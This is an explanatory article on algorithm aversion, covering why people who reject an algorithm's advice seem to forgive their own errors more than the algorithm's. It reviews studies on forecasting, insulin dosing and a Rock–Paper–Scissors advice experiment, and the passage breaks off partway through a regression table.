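# Why people who reject an algorithm's advice forgive their own errors more readily than the algorithm's

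## What it means to follow, reject and judge an algorithm's advice

Algorithmic advice is a recommendation from a statistical model or a machine-learning program that a person may follow or override. Store managers receive such advice on prices, and taxi drivers on where to look for passengers. Psychologists and economists have long studied when people follow it. A recurring suggestion is that people who override an algorithm forgive their own mistakes more readily than the algorithm's.

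In one round of Rock–Paper–Scissors, played at a computer against another person for money, a player picks rock. A program that searches the opponent's earlier moves for patterns then recommends scissors. The player keeps rock and loses to the opponent's paper, which scissors would have beaten. In the next round, the program again recommends a different move from the one the player picks, and the player has to decide whether the last result is a reason to switch.

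*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment made up of rounds like this one, and its terms suit the wider subject. Advice is *supporting* when it agrees with the choice the person has already made and *contradicting* when it differs. *Rejecting* advice means making a final choice other than the recommended one. Contradicting advice is the informative kind, because if the program had also recommended rock, an observer couldn't tell whether a player who stayed with rock was trusting the program or ignoring it.

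The *forgone outcome* is what the option not taken would have yielded. Here it was a win. Had the program recommended paper, the forgone outcome would have been a draw, and the player would have learned that the program's move wouldn't have won either, though it was better than the player's own. Outside the laboratory, people often never see the forgone outcome. A manager who turns down an applicant against a program's recommendation doesn't find out how that applicant would have done in the job, and so can't tell whether the rejection was a mistake.

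### Where the question came from

The subject goes back to *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast from the facts about a person. An expert can weigh the facts informally, or a formula can combine them mechanically. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, reports that Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas did better. The 2015 paper uses "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, which includes a short sum on paper as well as a machine-learning program.

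Later reviews largely supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Grove and Meehl's earlier *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* had described the mechanical method as almost invariably equal or superior, and the 2000 results suggest that the two methods were often about equal. The 10% is an average over studies from the last century, so a particular program today may have a larger edge, a smaller one or none.

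When researchers showed experts the results in the 1950s, many doubted that a simple linear formula could beat their judgement, according to *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019). For decades the evidence of this resistance was mostly anecdotal. An early exception was a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, which Dietvorst and colleagues cite, in which people who knew more about the domain relied less on the algorithm's forecasts and did worse as a result. Logg and colleagues similarly found that professionals who make forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

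Dietvorst and colleagues named the resistance *algorithm aversion*, meaning that people avoid an algorithm even though it predicts better than the human alternative, particularly after seeing it err. Other writers who use the term often leave out that last part. Logg and colleagues complain that later papers cite the work as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, even though its participants who had not seen either forecaster perform chose the algorithm more often than the human.

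*Algorithm appreciation* is the contrasting finding, that people give advice more weight when they believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from a person. Logg and colleagues measured it by how far people moved. Participants made an estimate, received advice and then estimated again. The weight on advice is the change in the estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice:

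weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and all of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds. Someone who moved from 143 to 153 pounds had gone halfway to the advice, which counted as giving it a weight of 50%. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 45% when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

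Aversion and appreciation are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The appreciation experiment compared an algorithm with other people as sources of advice, and participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues describe aversion as appearing once people have seen the algorithm make mistakes and must choose between its forecasts and a human's, often their own.

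People discount advice from everybody, so rejecting an algorithm's advice doesn't necessarily show distrust of the algorithm. People would generally be more accurate if they averaged their own estimate with that of a single randomly chosen adviser, which means giving the advice a weight of 50%, but Logg and colleagues put the usual weight at 30–35%. A player who sticks with rock may distrust the program, or may overrate their own guess and would have ignored a friend's advice too. To tell the two apart, an experiment needs a human adviser for comparison, or at least a separate measure of the player's confidence in each source.

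### A good decision can lose

Our player lost the round after rejecting the advice. Was the rejection a mistake? The loss alone doesn't settle it.

Suppose a task has two options, one of them right, and the program is right in 60% of the rounds where it disagrees with the person. The person's own choice is then right in the other 40%. Unless the person can tell in advance which rounds the program will get wrong, following its advice is the correct decision every time. Even so, a person who follows it will lose some rounds through bad luck, and one who rejects it will win some through good luck despite having decided badly.

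Short records mislead more than people might expect. Over five rounds in which the person contradicts such a program, the program has a 92% chance of erring at least once, and the person has about a 32% chance of coming out ahead. Even after 25 such rounds, the person's chance of coming out ahead is roughly 15%. So a fair number of people will have seen themselves beat a program that is better than they are.

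Smaller advantages are even harder to see. Suppose a program is right in 60 rounds out of 100 and the person it advises is right in 55. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the whole gap of five comes from the rounds in which they disagree. If they disagree in 35 rounds, the program is right in 20 and the person in 15, which feels to the person like a fairly even contest.

Outcomes can still be relevant. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards's remark that a decision is "a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds. But they accept that when similar decisions follow one another, a result can properly change someone's view of the odds. In their example, someone drawing from a deck of cards learns about the odds from each draw if they don't know what share of the deck is red, but not if they know the deck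 is ordinary and put each card back.

The same reasoning gives a rough standard for how much one error should count. Suppose a newcomer thinks the program is equally likely to be right 60% of the time or 40% of the time. One error lowers the probability that it is right 60% of the time from 50% to 40%. One success then raises that probability back to 50%, so one success offsets one error. The standard is less simple when people compare the program with themselves. Someone with years of experience of their own judgement has a better idea of their own accuracy than of an unfamiliar program's, so they learn less from one more error of their own than from an early error by the program. It can therefore be reasonable for them to lose more confidence in the program than in themselves.

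People seem to give outcomes more weight than this. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the odds, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision at 0.85 on average when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician knew the same things in both versions. Students whom the researchers asked felt that outcomes should not affect their ratings. In decisions about money gambles, participants also judged a choice more favorably when the option not taken turned out badly.

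Twenty students is a very small sample, but a larger study found the same result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The gap in ratings between successful and failed operations was large, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. It was 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count, although that estimate is imprecise.

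However, outcome bias alone can't explain why people would favour their own judgement over an algorithm's. Someone who judged all decisions equally by their results would turn against whichever had led to a loss, the algorithm or their own judgement. There must also be a reason people judge the two differently, and researchers have proposed more than one.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

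*Error asymmetry* is the claim that people lose more confidence after an algorithm's error than after an equal error of their own or of another person. Dietvorst and colleagues illustrate it with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. They suggest that most people would shrug off this error, but that many would be reluctant to use a GPS device again in a similar situation if it had made the same one.

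*Persistence* is the claim that people repeat their last decision, in this case to reject the advice, whatever the last result was. The claim is about behaviour rather than confidence, so it could be true of someone who has no opinion about the program.

The *switching threshold* is how strong the evidence must be before a person changes from following an algorithm's advice to rejecting it, or back. The remaining claim is that this threshold is higher for returning to an algorithm than for leaving it.

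These ideas often appear together. Gill and colleagues, who call their study exploratory, write that participants who reject advice tend to keep rejecting it, and in the same sentence that this shows "greater tolerance for their own errors". Shortly afterwards they suggest a high threshold for changing behaviour. They could observe the repeated rejection directly, but the tolerance and the threshold are interpretations of it, which may be right.

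An invented case shows how the claims differ. Three bakers decide each morning whether to bake a large batch or a small one, and each has a program that recommends one or the other. The case covers only the mornings when the program's recommendation differs from the baker's own judgment, so exactly one of the two is right.

Ada keeps a trust score for the program and another for herself, and follows whichever is higher. The program loses 10 points for an error and gains 10 for a correct call, while Ada loses or gains 5. The program starts at 75 and Ada at 70, so she follows it. It errs and her own choice turns out to be right, so the program falls to 65 and she rises to 75. The next morning she rejects its advice, but the program is right and she is wrong. The scores return to 75 and 70, and she follows the program again. Ada penalizes the program's errors twice as heavily as her own, which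 is an error asymmetry. Yet a single error, whether hers or the program's, is enough to make her switch.

Ben thinks equally well of the program and of himself, and an error lowers his opinion of either by the same amount, but he doesn't act on these opinions. Each day he does what he did the day before, except on the first of the month, when he switches, without looking at the record, between following the program's advice and rejecting it. His rejections persist through any number of losses, but he needs no more evidence to return to the program than to leave it, because he uses evidence for neither decision.

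Clara is as fair as Ben, and she does act on results. She can cancel her program's subscription for free but must pay to renew it. She cancels after one loss with the program and renews only after three losses without it. Her threshold for returning is higher than her threshold for leaving, even though she judges the program's errors no more harshly than her own. Given the fee, she may well be right to wait.

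Suppose a researcher sees only what each baker does the morning after first losing by rejecting the program's advice. Ada goes back to the program, so she looks the most willing to forgive it, although she judges it most harshly. Ben and Clara both reject it again, so they look identical. The researcher would need to see a longer run of losses to tell Ben and Clara apart, and to ask Ada about her confidence to find out what she thinks.

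## Whether an error costs an algorithm more confidence than it costs a person

In five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a human make them, both, or neither. They then staked money on one of the two forecasters and rated their confidence in each.

### Betting on the model or on oneself

In the first experiment, 361 people played an MBA admissions officer. They read a few facts about each applicant, such as test scores, work experience and essay quality, and forecast how successful the applicant had been compared with classmates, as a percentile. The applicants were real former students, so the researchers could check every forecast. Participants also learned that the admissions office had a statistical model, based on hundreds of past students, that used the same facts.

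The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and after each one saw their own answer, the model's answer and the true one. Another group also made 15 practice forecasts but saw only their own answers and the true ones. The model group watched the model's forecasts instead of making their own, and the control group neither made nor saw any practice forecasts.

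Participants then faced ten official forecasts, worth $1 each if they came within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The choice covered all ten forecasts and they received no feedback along the way, so they could not switch after a bad one.

The other four experiments varied this design. One showed all 206 participants both forecasters, to check whether the result depended on how the bonus worked. Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, changed the task to ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers, with ten practice forecasts and a single official one. In the last, 354 people chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment.

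The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's in the MBA task and nearly twice as large in the airline task, so every group would have earned more by betting on the model. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model forecast bet on it less often than those who had not. Seeing the human forecast did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

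The table below gives the results of those four experiments. Confidence runs from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot), and each arrow goes from the control group's confidence to that of the group that saw only that forecaster. The last two columns compare people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model. Their figures are estimates worked back from the published test statistics, assuming that participants split about evenly between model and human.

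| Experiment | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the human | Fall in share betting on the model, in percentage points | Same fall among people who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA task, model or self (361 people) | 3.04 → 2.49 | 2.70 → 2.47 | 41 | 33 |
| Airline task, model or self (410) | 3.40 → 3.34 | 2.85 → 2.90 | 13 | 10 (not significant) |
| Airline task, model or self (1,036) | 3.75 → 3.34 | 2.92 → 2.78 | 16 | 12 |
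| MBA task, model or stranger (354) | 3.30 → 2.86 | 3.11 → 2.79 | 24 | 17 |

Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and the human forecast, and 610 of them saw the model do better in practice. Even these people tended to bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it forecast. The larger airline experiment is probably the cleanest test. People who do worse than the model are usually the weaker forecasters, who may differ from everyone else in other ways. That hardly matters in this experiment, because about nine in ten people did worse than the model. The gap in how often people bet on the model was still about 12 percentage points.

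Dietvorst and colleagues found that seeing the model forecast significantly lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human forecast significantly lowered confidence in the human only when the human was a stranger. This fits the idea that errors lower confidence more in an algorithm than in a person, but it doesn't establish it, because a significant fall and a non-significant one may not differ reliably from each other. When the human was a stranger, the falls were fairly close, at 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the person. In the first experiment, where participants rated their confidence in themselves, the falls were 0.55 for the model and 0.23 for the participants. If the gap really is larger when people judge themselves, they are more lenient towards themselves than towards other people, and the algorithm's disadvantage against a stranger is modest.

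People also expected more of the model to begin with. In the larger airline experiment, the control group guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they themselves would rank 17 exactly right. People who had watched the model guessed 15 for it, and people who had only tried the task themselves guessed 8 for themselves. The estimate for the model therefore fell by almost twice as many states, but both estimates fell by about half. Both were still too high, since the model actually got 6 right and the humans got 2. If anything, people's estimate of themselves should have fallen by the larger proportion.

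Lost confidence also does not explain all of the bets. After seeing the model forecast, people were on average about equally confident in it and in the human, yet they mostly bet on the human. Most of those who rated the two equally bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model forecast. In the larger airline experiment, among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it forecast bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may not capture everything people feel about a model they have seen err.

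The experiment on bonuses suggests that how easy the task feels also matters. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a generous margin. Their confidence in themselves averaged 3.20, against 2.67 under the stricter rules, while their confidence in the model was about the same under all the rules. They were also less likely to bet on the model. So people may reject an algorithm because they have become surer of themselves, even when their opinion of the algorithm hasn't changed.

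According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), Prahl and Van Swol showed in 2017 that people rely less on algorithmic advice after seeing it err, even when it outperforms human judgement. Kilburn and Jackson (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, similarly report that prior experience reduced trust in decision aids. But it is sensible to trust an adviser less after it errs. To show an asymmetry, a study must compare this loss of trust with the loss when a person makes the same errors.

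### What ordinary learning would predict

Some of the difference may arise because people know much less about a new algorithm than about themselves, and this effect is easy to underestimate.

Statisticians often describe a belief about someone's accuracy with a Beta distribution, which works like a tally. A person whose belief is Beta(a, b) reasons as if they had already seen a correct forecasts and b wrong ones. They expect the next forecast to be correct with probability

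a / (a + b)

Each new success adds one to a, and each new error adds one to b.

Suppose a forecaster knows her own judgement well, and her belief about its accuracy is Beta(60, 40), so she expects to be right 60% of the time. One more error changes this belief to Beta(60, 41) and lowers her estimate from 0.600 to 0.594. She knows much less about a new algorithm but is more optimistic about it. Her belief about its accuracy is Beta(3, 1), which gives an estimate of 0.75. One error changes this belief to Beta(3, 2) and lowers the estimate to 0.60. She has applied the same rule to the same error, but her estimate for the algorithm has fallen about 25 times as far as her estimate for herself. A second error by the algorithm would lower its estimate to 0.50, and she would have good reason to go back to her own judgement.

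This explanation makes two predictions that would not follow if she were simply unfair to the algorithm. First, successes should also change her opinion of the algorithm more than her opinion of herself. One success raises her estimate for the algorithm from 0.75 to 0.80, but her estimate for herself only from 0.600 to 0.604. Second, the difference should shrink as she sees more of the algorithm's forecasts. After 100 forecasts, 70 of them correct, her belief is Beta(73, 31), and another error lowers her estimate only from 0.702 to 0.695.

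The results of the comparison with the stranger are also consistent with ordinary learning. Participants in that experiment knew little about either forecaster, so they had less reason to react differently to the two, and their confidence in each fell by more similar amounts.

A steep fall in confidence doesn't by itself justify rejecting the model, so this explanation has more trouble with people who saw the model outperform them. Suppose that in 15 practice rounds the model is right nine times and the forecaster six times. Her estimate of the model's accuracy falls from 0.75 to 0.63, and her estimate of her own falls from 0.60 to 0.57. She has lost much more confidence in the model, but it is still the better choice because she expects it to be right more often than she is.

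In the participants' defense, the real MBA task was much harder than this. The model came within five percentiles of the truth about 18% of the time and the humans about 14%, or roughly three and two hits in 15 rounds. After those results, our forecaster would rate the model at 0.32 and herself at 0.54, so she would keep betting on herself even though the model had just beaten her.

But she reaches that conclusion only by counting her long record at other things as a record at forecasting the success of MBA students, a task that was new to the participants. If she and the model both do badly on the same 15 applicants, the most likely explanation is that applicants are hard to forecast, and she should lower her estimates of both her own accuracy and the model's. The reply also fails for the stranger, because nobody knew the stranger's long record. People who saw the model beat the stranger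 had reason to be less enthusiastic about the model than before, but it had still forecast better than the stranger in the only comparison they had seen.

So ordinary learning can explain much of the difference in confidence. It doesn't explain why people reject an algorithm they have just seen outperform them, unless they bring to the task more confidence in themselves than their results there justify.

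### Insulin doses

Participants in the 2015 experiments chose only once. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) point out in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* that studies of whether people use algorithms have mostly been cross-sectional, meaning they measure each person at a single point in time. Outside the laboratory, people often use the same program for months and see many of its errors and many of their own.

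Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* describes a study of 221,000 decisions about insulin doses by patients who could use an algorithm or their own judgement. The Wisconsin School of Business's page *Jordan Tong* credits the study to Lin, Kim and Tong and lists it as accepted by the journal *Management Science* in 2026. Patients turned to the algorithm after their own mistakes more than they retreated from it after its mistakes, which is the opposite of what the 2015 account predicts. In an invented example, a patient who normally uses the algorithm for 70% of her doses might drop to 67% after one of its mistakes but rise to 76% after one of her own.

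Errors here counted less against the algorithm than against the patients, in a setting where mistakes can damage the patient's health. This kind of comparison matters most for the claim that people forgive themselves too easily, because it sets the algorithm's errors against the patients' own.

Mistakes are harder to identify here than in the MBA task, where the true percentile showed how far off each forecast had been. A patient's blood sugar depends on what she ate and how active she was as well as on the dose she took, and she never learns what the other dose would have done. Lin and coauthors write that they "interpret and test" the 2015 hypothesis with these data, and that test depends on a rule for telling a mistaken dose from a reasonable one that was followed by a bad result.

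Habit can also look like a reaction to mistakes. A patient who uses the algorithm for nine doses in ten will usually return to it after overriding it, whether the override went well or badly. A fair test therefore compares her behaviour after a bad result with her behaviour after a good one.

Lin and coauthors ran a controlled experiment, which avoids some of these difficulties, to find out why their result differed from the earlier ones. The asymmetry favoured humans when people made a single decision, as in 2015, but favoured the algorithm when they decided repeatedly. The researchers conclude that feedback about performance is not a fundamental cause of algorithm aversion, and that in repeated use it may lead people to adopt algorithms more.

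Ordinary learning accounts for part of this. Patients who have watched an algorithm recommend hundreds of doses know it well, so another error should only slightly reduce their confidence in it. By the same reasoning, another error of their own should only slightly reduce their confidence in themselves. Learning should therefore shrink the asymmetry towards zero, but Lin and coauthors found that it reversed. This may be because a repeated choice carries less risk. Someone who commits to a model for ten forecasts has to accept all its errors, whereas someone who tries it for one dose can drop it at the next. After making a mistake, a patient may therefore see little harm in trying the algorithm.

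Repetition alone doesn't guarantee this, since the Rock–Paper–Scissors players who kept rejecting the program's advice also decided round after round.

### The same errors under different names

In the 2015 experiments, the humans and the algorithm made different errors, and the humans' errors were larger. More recent experiments show people identical performances and change only whether they are attributed to a human or an algorithm.

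Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suspected that people are hard on whichever decision-maker is the unusual choice, which in most studies has been the algorithm. They ran two experiments with 1,199 participants in total. In the first, 594 people read about a fictional college that tested its admissions process on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. The reviewer, described to some participants as a human officer and to others as an algorithm, had to pick out those 30 and missed 16.

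The researchers separately varied which of the two was the conventional method. They said the conventional method had been in use for ten years, was used by 85% of the field and was essential to running the system. Participants then rated how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about the reviewer's continued use. The researchers averaged the two ratings into one score from 1 to 6.

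When human officers were the convention, people judged the algorithm's misses more harshly than the human's identical misses, with scores of 5.01 and 4.23. When algorithms were the convention, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31. It shrank mostly because people became stricter with the human, whose score rose by 0.37, while the algorithm's score fell by only 0.10.

The second experiment set the story in a factory that checks the quality of loudspeakers. Tariq and colleagues report that, across the two experiments, presenting algorithms as conventional reduced the bias against them and sometimes removed it. When participants were asked who should do the job in future, this presentation even produced a bias against humans who had made errors. But the participants were judging a story and had no money at stake. They were also judging other people's mistakes, so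 the results don't show how they would have treated their own.

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025), 900 people each looked at 24 track records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. For each record, they decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. All participants saw the same records, but one group believed they came from an AI model, another from a human forecaster and a third from rolls of dice.

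The researchers compared each record with its mirror image, in which every result is swapped. For example, a record of eight results with failures only in the fifth and seventh places has six successes, and its mirror image has two. If people count on a success far more often after the first record than after the second, past results matter a lot to them. Past results mattered most when people thought the source was human, less when they thought it was an AI, and least when they thought it was dice. A record with more failures therefore reduced people's trust more when they thought the forecaster was human than when they thought it was an AI, the opposite of what we would expect if people judged algorithms' errors more harshly.

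People reacted similarly to a streak of successes whether they attributed it to an AI or to a human, whereas with dice they strongly expected streaks to break. Herold and colleagues also told participants truthfully whether they had judged the records well or badly, then let them choose an AI or a human source for one more round. The feedback's effect on that choice did not differ significantly between people who had judged the AI's records and those who had judged the human's.

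But people may just dislike getting answers from a machine, whatever its record. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates two reasons why someone might favour a human's answer. One is a belief that humans are better at the task, and the other is a preference, felt as reluctance to choose an algorithm even when its answer is just as good.

If people rate chatbots lower because they expect worse answers, the gap should shrink as their information improves, but a gap that comes from plain dislike should not. Suppose someone expects economists' answers to deserve 6 out of 10 on average and a chatbot's to deserve 4, and then reads an answer that seems to deserve 7. If she can't judge the subject well, she might give her expectation and her reading equal weight, and so rate the answer 6.5 if it came from an economist and 5.5 if it came from a chatbot. If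 she can judge it well and puts 90% of the weight on her reading, the ratings become 6.9 and 6.7, and the gap falls from 1 point to 0.2. If she instead took off one point because she disliked chatbots, the gap would stay at one point however well she could judge the answer.

Antoniou tested this by asking people online to judge five answers to economic questions as correct or incorrect. Some questions were objective and others were matters of opinion, and the answers supposedly came from human economists or from AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers, and Antoniou found no sign that belief and preference had cancelled each other out.

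Participants in this experiment didn't see a source make a mistake and then decide whether to trust it again, so it doesn't test the error asymmetry directly. It does make it less likely that the asymmetry arises because people start out with a general dislike of algorithms and use errors to justify it. Antoniou also cites a 2023 experiment by Germann and Merkle in which investors had no strong preference between a human and an algorithm as intermediary and paid attention mainly to returns.

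### Which errors do the damage

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) summarises two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as its error got smaller or the human's got larger. People turned away from the AI when its error was larger than they expected from a human, but not when it was only larger than they expected from the AI.

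This may help to explain why people in the 2015 experiments avoided a model that was better than they were. In the first MBA experiment, the control group expected their own forecasts to come within five percentiles of the truth 37% of the time. The model did so about 18% of the time, which was more often than people actually did but far less often than they expected to. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected to miss a state's true rank by about eight places on average, and the model missed by about four. Seeing the model's performance alongside the human's reduced bets on the model by about 16 percentage points there, compared with 41 in the MBA experiment. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is suggestive at best, and some aversion remained even in the airline task.

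In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman studied blatant mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise as mistakes. In experiments with a predictive model and a large language model, blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot. Participants avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had made the same one. The researchers also repeated an influential earlier study and found signs that blatant mistakes contributed to the algorithm aversion seen there.

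If that is right, some of the apparent asymmetry could come from the kinds of mistakes algorithms make. Suppose a program and a doctor are wrong equally often, but any patient would notice the program's errors, while only another doctor would catch the doctor's. Patients will lose more confidence in the program, even if they apply the same standard to both.

People can also judge a human adviser more harshly than an algorithm. *Till Tech Do Us Part*, an experiment by Kormylo and colleagues that appears in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, put participants in a financial market where an adviser might betray them. The monetary risk was the same whether the adviser was a human expert or an algorithm. Participants rejected advice from the human experts but not from the algorithms, and this rejection cut their earnings by 20%. Bad advice from a person can look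 like bad faith, which people seem less ready to suspect in an algorithm.

People are most likely to lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person when the job is one that humans normally do and they make a single binding choice after seeing errors that are obvious or larger than they would expect from a human. The difference shrinks when the algorithm's errors are small or when the algorithm is the established method. Herold and colleagues found that when a human and an algorithm had identical records of successes and failures, people gave more weight to the human's results.

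Most of the recent experiments compare an algorithm with another person. The evidence on people's own errors comes mainly from two studies, which disagree. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who made a single choice were easier on themselves than on the algorithm, but Lin and coauthors found that patients who chose repeated doses were easier on the algorithm.

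## What players did after rejecting advice in Rock–Paper–Scissors

The Rock–Paper–Scissors experiment by Gill and colleagues also compares how people react to their own errors and to an algorithm's, and it tracks those reactions from round to round. After every round, players could see how the option they had turned down would have done, so their own errors were as visible as the algorithm's.

The 176 participants had an average age of 23, and nearly nine in ten were students. Each played four sets of 50 rounds in a university computer laboratory. In the first set they played each other without advice, and in the second they played against the program. For another set, the researchers randomly picked 88 of them to receive the program's advice while playing against the other 88, who had none. In the remaining set, all 176 had advice and played against a second copy of the program. The main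 results come from the 88 who had advice against a human opponent.

The program was a top performer in an online contest for Rock–Paper–Scissors programs, and the researchers trained it on about 10,000 rounds against people. It compares the opponent's recent moves, up to 25 rounds back, with sequences from earlier play and chooses its move based on how often those sequences occurred. This lets it exploit habits such as repeating a move after a win and changing it after a loss. When the program played the participants directly, it beat 59.7% of them over 50 rounds, tied with 6.8% and lost to 33.5%. The participants knew only that it was professionally programmed for the game.

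Players earned two points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss. The researchers paid them €8 for attending, plus €1 for each point in 12 randomly selected rounds, three from each set.

### How often players rejected the advice

Players rejected contradicting advice 50.2% of the time. They rejected supporting advice only 6.1% of the time, since that meant abandoning a move that they and the program had both picked. The overall rejection rate was 35.2%, which implies that the program contradicted the player in about two rounds out of three, as we would expect if the two picked their moves independently.

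Players didn't accept the program's advice more often with practice. They rejected 49.0% of the advice that contradicted them in the first 25 rounds and 51.3% in the last 25. On average they scored 50.13 points, where 50 is an even match, and half of them lost the 50-round game to an opponent who had no adviser.

Players varied widely around these averages. The half who rejected less turned down 19.8% of all advice and outscored their opponents. The other half turned down 50.9% and scored less than their opponents, and the gap between the two groups grew as the game went on. The groups may have differed in skill, so the comparison doesn't prove that rejecting the advice caused the lower scores.

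Players who had seen the program recommend more winning moves in the first five rounds rejected its contradicting advice less often afterwards (correlation −0.29). Those who had seen it recommend more losing moves in the first 25 rounds rejected such advice more often afterwards (correlation 0.30). The players' own early record had no significant relation to later rejection, whichever stretch of rounds the researchers used.

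Players neither blamed themselves for their errors nor credited themselves for their successes. Their opinion of the program rose after its successes about as much as it fell after its errors. Their apparent forgiveness of their own errors resembles ordinary learning by people who already have a settled view of their own ability but are still forming one of the program.

### What a result reveals about the advice

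The rules limit what result the rejected move could have had. Suppose a player keeps rock after the program recommends something else.

A player who rejects the program's advice and plays rock can lose only to paper. The program must have advised paper or scissors, which would have drawn or won. The same reasoning applies to the other moves, so whenever a player rejects advice to play a different move and loses, the program's move would have done better.

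If she wins with rock, her opponent played scissors. The program's move would have done worse than hers, since paper would have lost and scissors would have drawn. If she draws, her opponent also played rock, so the program's move would have won if it was paper and lost if it was scissors.

The same logic applies to players who follow advice that contradicts their first choice, except that the first choice is now the forgone option. A player who follows that advice and loses would always have done better with her first choice.

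A loss therefore always counts against the player's decision, and a win always counts in its favour. A draw can count either way, so the player has to check how the other move would have done. Someone who notices only the result could easily treat a draw as harmless even when the other move would have won.

### What players did in the next round

The table below shows how often players rejected advice in the next round, depending on what had just happened. It covers contradicting advice only.

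| Result of the last round | What the option not taken would have done | Rejected next after following | Rejected next after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Drawn or lost | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| Draw | Won or lost | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Loss | Drawn or won | 37.1% | 58.0% |

Players who had followed the advice were less likely to follow it again after a draw than after a win, and less likely still after a loss. Players who had rejected it were equally likely to reject it again after a win and after a draw, and most rejected it again even after a loss. The pattern is similar when supporting advice is included, with players who had rejected advice rejecting it again 55.2% of the time after a win, 56.3% after a draw and 38.9% after a loss.

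Gill and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how each combination of decision and result relates to the chance of rejecting the next piece of advice. They compared each player's rounds with one another, which largely removes the effect of some people rejecting more often than others. The estimates are in log-odds. If a player has a 75% chance of rejecting, the odds are 3 to 1. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds to 6 to 1, a chance of about 86%.

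The regressions use as their baseline a round in which the player followed the advice and drew. Compared with that baseline, rejecting contradicting advice raises the log-odds of rejecting the next advice by 0.94 after a win, 0.95 after a draw and 0.28 after a loss. The increase after a loss is only marginally significant.

A further regression accounts for what would have happened if the player had followed the advice. After a player rejected the advice and lost, the log-odds of rejecting again were 0.49 above the starting point if the program's move would have drawn. If the program's move would have won, they were 0.06 above the starting point, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

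Gill and colleagues conclude that players were stricter with the algorithm than with themselves. In their interpretation, players who rejected the advice were as satisfied with a draw as with a win, and after a loss they still tended to reject advice unless they saw that the advice they had rejected would have won. The researchers suggest that players reluctant to follow the algorithm have a high threshold for changing their behaviour. They connect this with earlier arguments that people are less sensitive to forecasting errors when outcomes are very uncertain.

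### The same results from another starting point

The comparisons below were calculated from the published figures and do not appear in the article. They give less support to the idea that players were lenient with themselves.

When players rejected advice that contradicted their own choice and lost, 42.0% followed the program in the next round. When they followed such advice and lost, 37.1% rejected the program's advice in the next round. So after a loss, players abandoned their own judgement at least as readily as they abandoned the program. The difference of about five percentage points could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if players forgave their own errors more readily than the program's.

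The regressions give a similar result. Among players who had rejected the advice, a loss rather than a draw lowers the log-odds of rejecting again by 0.68, which roughly halves the odds. Among players who had followed it, a loss rather than a draw raises the log-odds of rejecting by 0.45, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. The difference between 0.68 and 0.45 may also be due to chance, but again there is no sign that players reacted less to losses after rejecting the advice than to losses after following it.

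Rejection looks unusually persistent in the article because the researchers used "followed and drew" as the baseline. That is a reasonable choice, but it is a round in which the player followed the advice. Players who rejected and lost had slightly higher log-odds of rejecting again than this baseline, which shows only that one loss didn't make them less likely to reject than players who had been following.

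The table below gives the same estimates against two baselines. The first column of figures comes from the article, and the second uses players who rejected the advice and drew as the baseline.

| Last round | Log-odds of rejecting next, compared with "followed and drew" | Compared with "rejected and drew" |
|---|---|---|
| Followed and won | −0.71 | −1.66 |
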